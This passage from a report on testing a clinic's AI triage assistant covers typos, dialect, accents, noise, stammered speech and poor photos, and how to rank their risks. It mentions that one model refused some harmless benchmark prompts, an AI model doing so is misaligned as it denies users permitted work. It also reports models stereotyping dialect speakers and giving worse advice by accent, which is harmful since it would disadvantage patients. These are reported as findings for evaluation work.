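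Random typos also differ from the ones people make. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Raoyuan Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typing errors in 12 languages (this is a different Zhao from the billing-support example). The program replaces, adds, drops or swaps letters. Each replacement comes from a neighbouring key, and each swap involves two adjacent letters typed by different hands. The program puts more typos in long words and in the later parts of words, and it doesn't change numbers. In English, people judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random ones.

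Random typos can lower a model's scores much more than realistic ones. On school-level maths problems in four languages, one Gemma model scored 42.7% when 40% of the words had realistic typos and 26.0% when they had random ones. With typos in 10% of the words, the scores were 53.8% and 46.9%. The type of typo made little difference on a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A clinic that tests its assistant with random typos may therefore overstate the danger, particularly where the assistant has to reason in several steps.

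The team tested 18 open models. Typos did the most harm in maths and the least in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also did more harm in some languages than in others. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average score in English but 17.5% in Bengali, so English results would be a poor guide to how the assistant handles typos from patients who write in Bengali. The program imitates typos made on physical keyboards, but many patients type on phones, where autocorrect can turn a harmless slip into a wrong word. The clinics can address this by collecting real errors from their own messages.

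Typos can also undermine a safeguard. The clinics might let the assistant answer alone only when it is confident and send everything else to a nurse. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose from a list of options and report a probability for each. They set a confidence threshold on clean text so that the model would reach a promised accuracy on the cases it decided alone. With ordinary typing noise, accuracy on those cases fell below the promised level. In exploratory runs, training with noise improved accuracy on noisy text without reducing it on clean text. If the clinics use a confidence threshold, they should set it using messages with the usual number of typos.

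### Dialect is more than noise

A model that learned mostly from standard text might process dialect the same way it processes misspelled words. If so, the clinics could test typos and skip dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects and produced a standard German version of each, which a native speaker checked. They showed ten models a passage from each of two writers, one in dialect and one in standard German, and asked which writer fitted adjectives such as "educated" or "sloppy".

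The models strongly associated dialect with negative traits. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect with lack of education. The researchers then replaced the dialect passage with standard German in which they had altered about half the words, either by misspelling them or by adding, removing or substituting words. This text produced weaker bias than the dialect did for every trait except friendliness. The difference was significant in all models for carelessness and rural background, and in most models for the other traits.

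So the models reacted at least partly to the dialect itself. However, the damaged text may not have been as far from standard German as the dialect was, since a Bavarian passage may spell well over half its words differently. The study also measured stereotypes, not whether the models understood the passages. It matters for the clinics because an assistant could fully understand a message in Scots and still treat its writer differently, for example by taking the symptoms less seriously.

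In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested how well an older model, Llama-2-7B, understood requests in German dialects. They used it with a small classifier, trained only on standard German, that identified the purpose of each request. The classifier was right for 94.2% of requests in standard German, 67.6% in South Tyrolean, 62.8% in Bavarian and 53.0% in Swiss German.

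They then trained the language model further on standard text with random spelling errors. This raised its accuracy on Bavarian to 77.8%, even though the errors didn't imitate any dialect. Further training on clean text raised it to only 71.7%. Typos and dialect both break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, so learning to handle one helps a model handle the other. But even after training on the misspelled text, the model's accuracy was nearly 18 points lower on Bavarian than on standard German, so the clinics can't use typo results in place of dialect results.

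### Does a stronger model remove the problem?

Buying the best model available might reduce the clinics' problems with spelling and style, but the evidence is mixed. In the multilingual typo study, the largest Gemma models lost 3.7% of their score when a tenth of the words had typos, while the smallest lost 9.9%. The OLMo models showed a similar pattern. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the medium-sized ones lost more.

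Elsewhere, the stronger model was sometimes more sensitive. In the email study, GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest original scores of the three models. Formal requests on ToolTalk lowered its score by 13.9 points and Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, which cut Terra's lead over Kimi from about 13 points to about 3. Across the style and dialect tests that all three models took, Terra's results changed significantly in 11 of 20 cases and Kimi's in only one. That count overstates the difference between them, because ungrammatical requests on ToolTalk lowered both models' scores by 9.3 points, but the drop was significant only for Terra. For German dialects, larger models showed stronger stereotypes than smaller ones from the same family in nearly all the significant comparisons based on dialect text.

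A stronger model will often make fewer mistakes in total, even on difficult messages. But it may still work much worse for some patients than for others, so the clinics need to repeat the comparison when they change models.

### Does synthetic dialect stand for real speakers?

Real dialect messages are scarce, so some studies generate them. The email study applied every rule for a dialect wherever it could. Hardly anyone writes like that, and Chen and colleagues call it a deliberate worst case. *DialectLLM* (2026), a system for generating conversations in different dialects, instead picks rules at random according to weights, so that a particular feature might appear in 60% of conversations. This should give a more typical mixture of features, as long as the weights match how the people concerned write.

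It is also hard to check whether generated dialect is any good. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained a model on Korean dialects, using real examples in one case and synthetic ones in another. On translating dialect into standard Korean, the original model scored 50.69, the one trained on real dialect 80.14, and the best one trained on synthetic dialect 69.45. The synthetic examples therefore achieved

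(69.45 − 50.69) ÷ (80.14 − 50.69) = 63.7%

of the improvement, although there were three times as many of them.

Han measured how well the models wrote in the right regional dialect by counting typical words. On this measure, training on synthetic data appeared to give 119.3% of the improvement that real data gave, because the word list used to generate the synthetic examples included every word used for scoring. Han then kept a fifth of the dialect words out of the generator and scored only those. On a related measure, the share of typical dialect words in the output, the apparent improvement fell from 91.8% to 8.1% of what real data gave. Scores that didn't depend on the word list hardly changed.

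Han's experiment concerned training data, so it is only indirect evidence about test messages, but the same problem exists with test messages. The email study used a program that produced dialect variants from lists of documented grammatical features, then checked the variants by counting such features. Passing that check shows that the program's rules changed the text, but not that a speaker of the dialect would write that way.

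For Scots, the clinics would face this problem if they generated messages from a list of Scots words and then used the same list to judge whether the messages were realistic. It would be better to start from real messages, since the clinics receive about 6,000 dialect contacts every month. With patients' permission, staff could remove the personal details from some of these and write a standard English version of each. They could then generate a synthetic Scots version from the standard one and test the assistant on all three. If the real and synthetic messages cause failures at similar rates and in similar cases, the clinics can use synthetic ones to enlarge the test set. If the real messages cause more failures, clinics that tested only on synthetic dialect would approve an assistant that fails these patients.

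## How accent, noise and image quality affect results

A typed message reaches the assistant's language model as the patient wrote it. A phone call first goes through a speech recogniser, which can change the words, and a photo's quality depends on the camera, the light and whoever is holding the phone. Results for typos and written dialect are therefore little help with three of the five variations on the clinics' list: background noise, stammered speech and poor photos.

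### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Someone writes down exactly what the speaker said, and software finds the fewest single-word changes that turn this reference into the recogniser's transcript. If S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number added and N the number of words in the reference, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N.

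Suppose a caller says "I have not had chest pain since Tuesday" and a speech recogniser outputs "I have had chest pain since Tuesday". It left out one of the eight words, so its word error rate is (0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 8 = 12.5%. A second recogniser outputs "And I have not had chest pains since Tuesday". It replaced one word and added another, so its rate is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 8 = 25%. The second transcript is harmless despite having twice the error rate of the first, which contains a symptom that the caller denied.

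A benchmark of workplace speech shows the same problem with real recognisers. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings containing 1,482 values that a computer would need exactly, such as phone numbers and file paths (ASR is automatic speech recognition). OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values, losing about 188, while Parakeet preserved 78.81%, losing about 314. A language model marked the transcripts and counted a value as preserved whenever it could recover the value, even if the recogniser had spelled it out in words.

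The clinics need a similar count for medical calls. Before testing, staff could mark the words the advice depends on, including symptoms, body parts, durations, drug names and doses, and small words such as "not". The share of these words transcribed correctly would be more useful than the word error rate, though it still wouldn't measure how often serious failures occur.

Short answers are especially hard to recognise. If the assistant asks about chest pain, the caller says "no" and the recogniser writes "I know", the word error rate is 200%. In *CARB* (2026), a dataset of spoken answers with their context, off-the-shelf recognisers had word error rates between 34% and 68% on one-word answers, probably because a single word gives them so little context. *CARB* also measures how often a recogniser writes the answer that would fit the context when the speaker said something else. In a clinic,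 that error would replace an unusual symptom with a common one, and the transcript would look sensible. An assistant that asks many yes-or-no questions should probably read the answers back to the caller.

Some apparent errors come from the reference transcript. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, includes a test on speech that mixes languages. The references were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, but the recogniser wrote in Latin letters, so software counted correctly recognised words as wrong. The paper therefore reports the result only as an upper bound. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) object that a single strict reference also penalises natural differences in spelling. For the purpose of giving advice, "arm" is a correct transcript of a Glaswegian caller's "airm", but the clinics would have to decide in advance whether to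 count it as one.

### Accents and ages

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues reported that five commercial speech recognisers got about 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones, a ratio of 1.8. More recent work mostly compares accents. On the *CARB* recordings, error rates were roughly twice as high for speakers whom annotators judged to have a heavy accent as for native speakers, with ratios from 1.4 to 2.3. After comparing the results with people's ratings of how acceptable the speech was, the researchers concluded that mispronounced words did not explain the gap. The two studies involve different speakers and systems, so the similar ratios don't prove that nothing has changed since 2020, but they also give no reason to think that the problem has gone away.

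Public comparisons of speech recognisers have been slow to cover accents. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 60 systems and wrote that the field tests mostly on short English recordings. In *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), Hugging Face announced new test recordings in several accents, which it keeps private so that developers can't tune their systems to them. The leaderboard's default average leaves these recordings out, so a buyer has to switch them on to see how they affect it.

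Egyptian and Nigerian English followed in November (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) covers African-accented English in several countries and fields of work, but its licence prohibits commercial use. A clinic with many Nigerian patients can use sources like these to choose which speech recognisers to try. They are less useful for a clinic in Glasgow, because a test set labelled "British" may contain hardly any Glaswegian speech.

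Age also affects recognition. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model for children's speech, which gets 31% of words wrong at ages 3 to 4, about 10% from 5 to 11 and 5% from 12 upwards. In every age group it makes fewer errors than OpenAI's Whisper and a version of Whisper trained further on a small amount of children's speech. A parent phoning a clinic may well hand the phone to a three-year-old so that the child can say where it hurts.

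### Noise, echo and the phone line

*REMORA* gives a breakdown of what noise does to a transcript. The researchers added noise to clean recordings until the speech was only 5 decibels louder, which is worse than the 10-decibel limit in the clinics' example. The word error rate was 10.58%, made up as follows:

| Type of error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrong word in place of the right one | 9.85 |
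| Missing word | 0.27 |
| Added word | 0.46 |

About 93% of the errors were wrong words. The clinics had planned for the assistant to ask callers to repeat anything inaudible, but that safeguard relies on gaps in the transcript, and noise caused hardly any gaps. The language model would instead receive a complete sentence containing wrong words. The clinics may need to use the recogniser's confidence score, or a separate measurement of the noise level, to decide when the assistant should ask again.

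Mild reverberation, the echo of a voice from nearby walls, harmed results as much as substantial noise did. The clinics' list doesn't include echo, but patients who use speakerphone in a tiled kitchen will produce plenty of it. The receptionists may never have mentioned it because people can easily understand echoing speech.

Software can add noise at an exact level and leave everything else unchanged, so any difference in the results can be attributed to the noise. However, people who phone from a loud street also raise their voices and stretch their vowels (the Lombard effect), which added noise doesn't reproduce. Before the clinics rely on artificially noisy calls, they should check a batch against some real ones.

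A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies above that range, so "sore" can sound like "four". Tests on studio recordings miss this effect. *Voice of India* uses unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, and Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* gives the results for ElevenLabs' speech recogniser, Scribe v2. Even when alternative spellings were allowed, its word error rate ranged from 5.9% in Hindi to 19.6% in Telugu.

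In Urdu, 52.3% of the word errors came from utterances that the recogniser misidentified as another language. Correcting this would lower the Urdu error rate by 7.62 percentage points. If the same thing happens with the clinics' Polish callers, the simplest fix may be to ask them at the start which language they want to speak.

None of these studies set out to measure stammering, so the clinics have to rely on their early comparison for evidence. They should be careful with the word error rate here too. If a caller says "p-p-pain" and the reference transcript contains only "pain", a recogniser that writes down the repetitions gets two extra errors, although the language model could easily ignore them. The failure identified in the hazard table, in which the recogniser cuts off a caller during a silent block, may remove only one or two words from the transcript. This will have little effect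 on the average error rate, but the missing words could include the symptom.

### Accents can change the answer as well as the transcript

*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI models as judges of interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. Everyone read the same script, so the content of the answers can't explain the difference. Either the models misrecognised some of the words, or they responded to the voices themselves. A transcription test would detect only the misrecognised words.

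Other studies suggest that voices do affect answers, though by how much depends on the model and the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the answers of audio models, which take in sound directly, shifted with the speaker's accent. As a check, the researchers repeated the test on a second collection of recordings, from 24 speakers. The average bias score was 8.25 on tasks that involved advice and 1.97 on reviewing candidates, the least affected task. The models' ranking from most to least biased was also similar in the two collections, with a correlation of 0.76. The higher score on advice tasks is a concern for the clinics because their assistant gives advice.

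*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found more mixed results. It used a language model as a judge to score how helpful several speech models' answers were. LFM2-Audio's average score was 0.59 points lower for Eastern European accents than for Southern British ones, while the largest difference between accents for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. When the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent's results differed significantly from those for mainstream American English.

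The answers were almost equally polite to everyone. The judge found no difference in respectfulness in 88% of comparisons, so clinic staff who checked a few calls for rudeness would probably notice nothing wrong.

A larger study, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026), found that accent had little effect. It tested nine audio models on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, read aloud in seven accents. Switching between a male and a female voice also made little difference, but the models were much more sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, scored between 80% and 82% on the English questions in every accent and voice. It averaged about 65% in Chinese and 63% in Korean, and reversing the answer options lowered its score by 0.5 to 6.75 points.

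I would give this result less weight for a clinic. All the voices were synthetic, and the accents may have been mild, since at least one of two ordinary speech recognisers made no errors on about 91% of the English clips. The multiple-choice questions also left no room for answers that were correct but less helpful. *VIBE* used real recordings and open-ended answers, which is closer to a worried patient phoning a clinic.

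The clinics' present assistant is partly protected from the effects of accent because its language model receives only a transcript. But the transcript also leaves out breathlessness, which should change the advice. If the provider switches to an audio model so that the assistant can respond to breathlessness, the model will also receive the caller's accent. The clinics should then have people with different accents read the same scripted calls, submit the script as text too, and compare the advice. If the spoken calls get worse advice even though the words come through correctly, the voice is probably the cause.

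### What poor photos lose

People tend to call all poor photos "bad quality", but the faults remove different information:

| Fault | What happens to the picture | What it could hide in a skin photo |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Light from one point spreads over several pixels | The edge of a mole, fine scaling |
| Low light | The sensor collects little light, so random variation is large | Slight differences in colour |
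| Compression | The phone or app discards fine detail, usually in colour more than in brightness | Small spots, faint redness |
| Glare | Some pixels reach their maximum value | Everything under the bright patch |
| Framing | Part of the subject lies outside the picture | How far a rash has spread, where on the body it is |

An artificial corruption test creates these faults in software. The team starts with clear photos for which clinicians have agreed on the right advice. A program applies one fault to each photo at several strengths, and the assistant answers every version. To imitate blur, for example, the program averages each pixel with more and more of its neighbours. If the assistant gives wrong advice on 4 of 200 photos when they are clear, 5 when they are mildly blurred and 30 when they are strongly blurred, the team knows roughly where the acceptable range for blur should end.

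Clinicians also have to look at the altered photos, because a strong enough alteration hides the affected skin. The correct response is then to ask for another photo. An assistant that gives confident advice instead has failed, even if that advice matches the advice for the original photo.

Such tests are easy to run and give exact pairs, but the imitation can be poor, as with low light. Light arrives in separate particles, and the random variation in their number is about the square root of the number collected. The count varies by about 100, or 1%, in a pixel that collects 10,000 particles, and by about 10, or 10%, in one that collects 100. A program that darkens a bright photo keeps the original 1% variation, so the result is much less grainy than a photo taken in a dim bedroom. A real phone would also smooth and sharpen the dim photo, which can erase the texture of a rash.

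The strengths of the alterations are also arbitrary, because "blur level 3" doesn't correspond to any known share of patients. The clinics can compare the altered photos with a random sample of uploads, including those the form rejected, and keep the strengths that produce photos like the ones patients send. It would be better to ask volunteers to photograph the same patch of skin twice with their own phones, once by a window and once by a bedside lamp.

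### Errors on clear pictures

The clinics can't blame the darkness for every error on a dark photo, because current models also make mistakes on pictures that are easy to see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, 316 of them with an image. Typical tasks were to count the mugs without steam or read the colours of letters in a neon sign. The prompts came in families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times.

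The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four prompts in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A single wrong answer can sharply lower the score on the stricter measure. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of its six tries, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the wrong answer, so the prompt scores one third. Its whole family also scores one third, even if the model answers the other three prompts correctly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused some harmless prompts.

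The single-try figure is closer to what the clinics' patients experience, since most send a photo once. If the assistant misread 3% of 10,000 photos a month, it would misread 300, though not all of those errors would lead to bad advice. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try. At that rate, 16 independent tries would all succeed only about 70% of the time, but all 16 succeeded 92.4% of the time because the model's failures were concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking such a model about the same photo again would hardly ever help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

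Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A language model classified the causes. A second model's classifications matched in 84% of cases and gave a visual share of 72%. A fairly high share was to be expected because more than half of the prompts included an image, but the models also did worse on those prompts. On the stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8 points lower on families with images than on those without, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower.

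Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A clinic that pays for the highest setting may therefore get better advice on typed messages but little improvement in how the model reads photos.

Staff will also find it hard to guess which photos are difficult for the assistant. People without tools answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. The best models were at least as accurate as a single person, but models did worst on the vision questions, where people did best. Questions that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than those that only three had solved. The clinics should therefore include photos that look trivial to a nurse, especially those where the number of spots or their position on the body matters.

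The percentages don't apply directly to a clinic. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the set is harder for models than everyday pictures. Some variants also have a different correct answer from the original, so not all of them preserve its meaning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids the first problem because its designers established, independently of how models performed, that people could solve the tasks. It contains 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, and current models showed consistent weaknesses on them. Neither benchmark systematically compares clear photos with blurred or dim ones, so the clinics still have to measure that difference.

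### When two conditions occur together

The usual way to compare variations is to change one at a time. That works if each has the same effect whatever the others are doing. When the effect of one factor depends on another, the two interact. These invented rates of serious failure in urgent calls show what an interaction can look like:

| | Quiet call | Noisy call |
|---|---|---|
| Accent that the recogniser handles well | 0.3% | 1.0% |
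| Accent that it handles badly | 1.0% | 6.0% |

A team that tests noise and accent only separately fills in every cell except the last. Each factor adds 0.7 points, so the team would expect a serious failure rate of 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.7% for callers with both. With 300 such calls a month, it would expect about 5 serious failures, but 18 would occur.

This interaction between accent and noise may arise because a recogniser can often identify an unfamiliar vowel from the words around it, but noise damages those words too. The high error rates on one-word answers in *CARB* fit this explanation, since a caller who says only "aye" provides no surrounding words.

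The measured pattern isn't always so simple. *PAREDA* (2026) is a collection of recorded research discussions in several accents. When the researchers played the recordings at 1.5 times their normal speed, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper API rose from about 18% to 26% on the Australian recordings and from 10% to 15% on the Indian ones. The Australian rate rose by more points, but both rates grew by about half, so whether accent and speed interact here depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. The clinics want to know how many extra patients get bad advice, so they should compare differences. Another recogniser's error rate on the Indian recordings almost quadrupled, to 17%, so the clinics also can't assume that an interaction measured on one system will hold for another.

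Two conditions can also raise error rates less together than their separate effects would suggest. When *PAREDA* combined fast speech with a mixture of accents, error rates were in the low to middle 20s. The mixture of accents made little further difference once the speech was fast, and *PAREDA* concluded that speed was the dominant problem. Fast speech and heavy noise also narrowed the gap between the best recogniser and the others. A clinic that pays extra for the recogniser with the best score on clear speech may therefore get less of an advantage on the fast or noisy calls it worries about most.

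Faults in photos often have a common cause. Dim light makes a phone's photos noisy and lengthens the exposure, so a shaking hand blurs them too. Testing blur only on bright photos and darkness only on sharp ones would miss the usual bedroom photo, which is both dark and blurred. Skin colour could matter too, because faint redness may be invisible on dark skin in light where it would still show on pale skin.

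The test plan sets out which combinations to cover. At this stage, the team can try a few pairs in the early comparison that share a cause or often occur together, such as elderly callers and television noise in care homes. Some pairs, such as a stammer with loud background noise, will be too rare to collect. For that pair, the team would have to record volunteers who stammer while playing street noise through their headphones, which makes them raise their voices as they would outdoors. The team can then mix the same noise into the recordings.

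## Ranking variations by risk

The clinics can now rank the five input variations on their list by multiplying three figures for each:

risk = frequency × added failure probability × severity

Frequency is the number of contacts a month that have the variation. The added failure probability is the failure rate on those contacts minus the rate on the same requests in plain form. If the assistant gives wrong advice on 8% of noisy calls, and would have done so on 2% of the same calls without the noise, the noise adds 6 percentage points. Using the full 8% would include mistakes that the assistant makes even without noise.

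Severity is the average harm from the extra failures. For the ranking, the clinics count any wrong advice as a failure, including an unneeded appointment, so the rates are higher than the rates of serious failure in earlier examples. Suppose they give 1 point to an unneeded appointment and 11 points to advice that keeps a patient at home who needs to be seen. If a tenth of the wrong answers on messages and calls keep such a patient at home, the average severity is

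0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

If half of the wrong answers on photos have the more serious outcome, perhaps because the assistant overlooks changing moles, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6. Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so the clinics can use weights of 1 and 3.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, use the term "expected risk" for the general form of this calculation, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the products. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but doesn't prescribe multiplication.

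Khlaaf takes a related measure, the Hazard Risk Index, from safety engineering. Assessors use it to compare hazards and decide which to control first. In her template, the index combines a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, with a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin gets 2B, meaning critical and probable. Assessors reassess the index after each set of mitigations and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

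Khlaaf describes the index as the product of probability and severity, but its codes combine a number and a letter, which cannot be multiplied. An organisation that uses the codes has to decide for itself whether 1D or 2B is more urgent. Estimating likelihood is also outside the scope of her paper, so the clinics need another way to get their failure probabilities.

### The clinics' ranking

The monthly contacts in this table are the clinics' earlier estimates. The added failure probabilities and severity weights are invented too.

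| Input variation | Contacts a month | Added failure probability | Extra failures a month | Severity weight | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or blurred photos | 2,000 | 10 points | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Loud background noise on calls | 4,000 | 6 points | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| Regional dialect in writing | 6,000 | 3 points | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Typos | 30,000 | 0.5 points | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Stammered speech | 200 | 20 points | 40 | 1 | 40 |

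Poor photos have by far the highest risk score, although they are the second rarest variation. Typos are 15 times as common but have a quarter of the score. The score of 600 for poor photos represents 200 patients who get wrong advice, multiplied by three because the clinics regard each of these failures as three times as bad as one on a typed message or a call.

### Total harm and risk to each person

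Stammered speech comes last because the clinics receive only 200 such calls a month. But a caller who stammers has a 20% chance of getting wrong advice because of the stammer, the highest figure in the table. Ranking by this probability gives the order stammered speech, photos, noise, dialect and typos, which is the reverse of the order by frequency.

With severity included, a single poor photo is worse than a single stammered call, at 10 × 3 = 30 against 20. However, a patient can take the next photo by a window, whereas a person who stammers will probably stammer on the next call too. Someone who stammers and phones five times a year can expect 5 × 0.20 = 1 extra piece of wrong advice. If the calls are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Writing about the AI Act, Gasiola and colleagues similarly point out that a harm improbable in one interaction can be very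 likely over a year or across many users, so an assessor has to specify which event the probability refers to.

The argument for ranking by total harm is that wrong advice is equally bad for a patient whether a stammer or a dark photo caused it. If the clinics have time to halve the added failures for only one variation, choosing dark photos spares 100 patients a month from wrong advice, while choosing stammered speech spares 20. Clinics that chose stammered speech would have to justify letting 80 more patients a month get wrong advice.

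The argument for a minimum level is that it protects individuals. People who stammer didn't choose to, and a ranking by total harm could put them last every year simply because there are few of them. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and a utility-based criterion, which compares the benefits of a safety measure with its cost. HSE objects to using only the utility-based criterion because it sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may have to bear.

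A limit on the difference between groups, as in Microsoft's goal F1, is no substitute for a minimum for each group, because a provider could meet the limit by making the assistant worse for fluent callers. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* and found it common among methods for making models fair. In cancer screening, for example, missing more cancers in men could narrow the gap between men and women without helping women. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require a minimum level of performance for every group and let it fall for one group only where that is necessary to improve it for another.

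A minimum level can be expensive. HSE notes that an equity-based criterion often leads regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, with costs out of proportion to the benefits. Bringing a group of ten patients with a very unusual speech disorder up to the minimum could use up the clinics' whole budget. The cost also depends on which rule the clinics follow. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) contrasts a maximum level of harm for every group with a rule that minimises the error of the worst-off group. Under a maximum, the clinics can turn to reducing total harm once every group is below it. If they always help the worst-off group, they may keep spending on it long after its service has become good.

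HSE combines the criteria by dividing risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Between the upper and lower limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that the organisation keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable. Below the lower limit, risks are so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions. For members of the public, HSE's guideline upper limit is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

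The clinics could apply the same idea to their ranking. Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice on 2% of plain contacts of every kind. The error rates with the variations are then 2.5% for typos, 5% for dialect, 8% for noise, 12% for photos and 22% for stammered speech. With a ceiling of 15% on the error rate, stammered speech moves to first place and the other four stay in order of total harm. With a ceiling of 4%, every variation except typos is over the limit, so the ceiling doesn't help the clinics choose between them. The clinics should therefore set the ceiling before they see any results, and ask people who stammer what error rate they would accept.

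### Why a count of faults is misleading

A team might also be tempted to rank variations by the number of different faults its testers have found in each. Zhao explains the problem with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that causes a failure only once in about 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 of them reduces the failure rate by

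100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year.

Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years reduces the failure rate by 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 failures a year, ten times as much. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from fixing a fairly small number of faults that cause frequent failures.

The number of faults found in a variation can be a misleading measure of its risk. The clinics' testers might find 40 Scots words that the assistant misunderstands, and one noise fault, in which the speech recogniser mixes words from the television into the caller's. If each Scots word appears in one contact a year, correcting all 40 prevents at most 40 failures a year. If the television fault causes 100 failures a month, correcting it prevents 1,200 a year. The number of faults also depends on where testers look, so a tester who grew up in Glasgow will find more dialect faults.

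A rare fault can still need immediate attention if it is severe enough. If one of the 40 words means chest pain, the clinics should correct that fault straight away.

### Disagreement about severity

Poor photos lead the ranking only because of their severity weight. Suppose a doctor points out that people who phone from the street have often just fallen ill there, so wrong advice on noisy calls is as dangerous as wrong advice on photos. If the clinics raise the weight for noisy calls from 1 to 3, the scores become

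noisy calls: 240 × 3 = 720
poor photos: 200 × 3 = 600

and the order reverses, although nothing about the assistant or its patients has changed.

These scores depend on somebody's opinion, but the clinics don't need to agree on exact weights. Photos come before noisy calls whenever a failure on a photo is more than 240 ÷ 200 = 1.2 times as bad as one on a noisy call. If one doctor thinks it is twice as bad and another thinks it is five times as bad, the order of these two stays the same. If a third thinks the failures are equally bad, the clinics have to settle the question or treat the two variations as joint first.

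Some organisations use money as the common unit. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million and often valued other injuries by how society rates them relative to the risk of death. Gasiola and colleagues object that money doesn't suit every kind of harm, such as damage to freedom of expression. They suggest ranking harms by severity on a coarse scale. Such a ranking is easier to agree on, but it doesn't show how many unneeded appointments are as bad as one missed cancer.

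Even with agreed weights, multiplying severity by frequency can produce a ranking that many people would reject. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, scored infections that Canadian blood donors could pass on. Epstein-Barr virus, with a severity of 100 and a frequency of 0.9, scored 90. HIV, with a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, scored only 0.1. HIV's frequency was probably so low because blood services had worked hard to reduce it, so the low score is not a reason to stop that work.

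An assessor can instead sort hazards by severity first and estimate probabilities only for the severe ones. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies this order, because it bans some uses of AI without weighing how likely the harm is. For the clinics, the assessor would first check which variations could hide an emergency, then count how often those occur.

Civil aviation sets a separate limit on the probability of failure for each level of severity, instead of using weights. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a failure with minor effects, such as passenger discomfort or slightly more work for the crew. Regulatory guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for such a failure, and less for more severe ones. The clinics could similarly allow far fewer missed emergencies than unneeded appointments, and rank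 each variation by how close it comes to each limit. Someone would still have to choose the limits, but without deciding how many unneeded appointments are as harmful as one missed emergency.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations avoid the arithmetic by using a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes this as a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, typically with three to eight bands on each. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Khlaaf's codes from 1A to 4E form such a grid, but without ratings.

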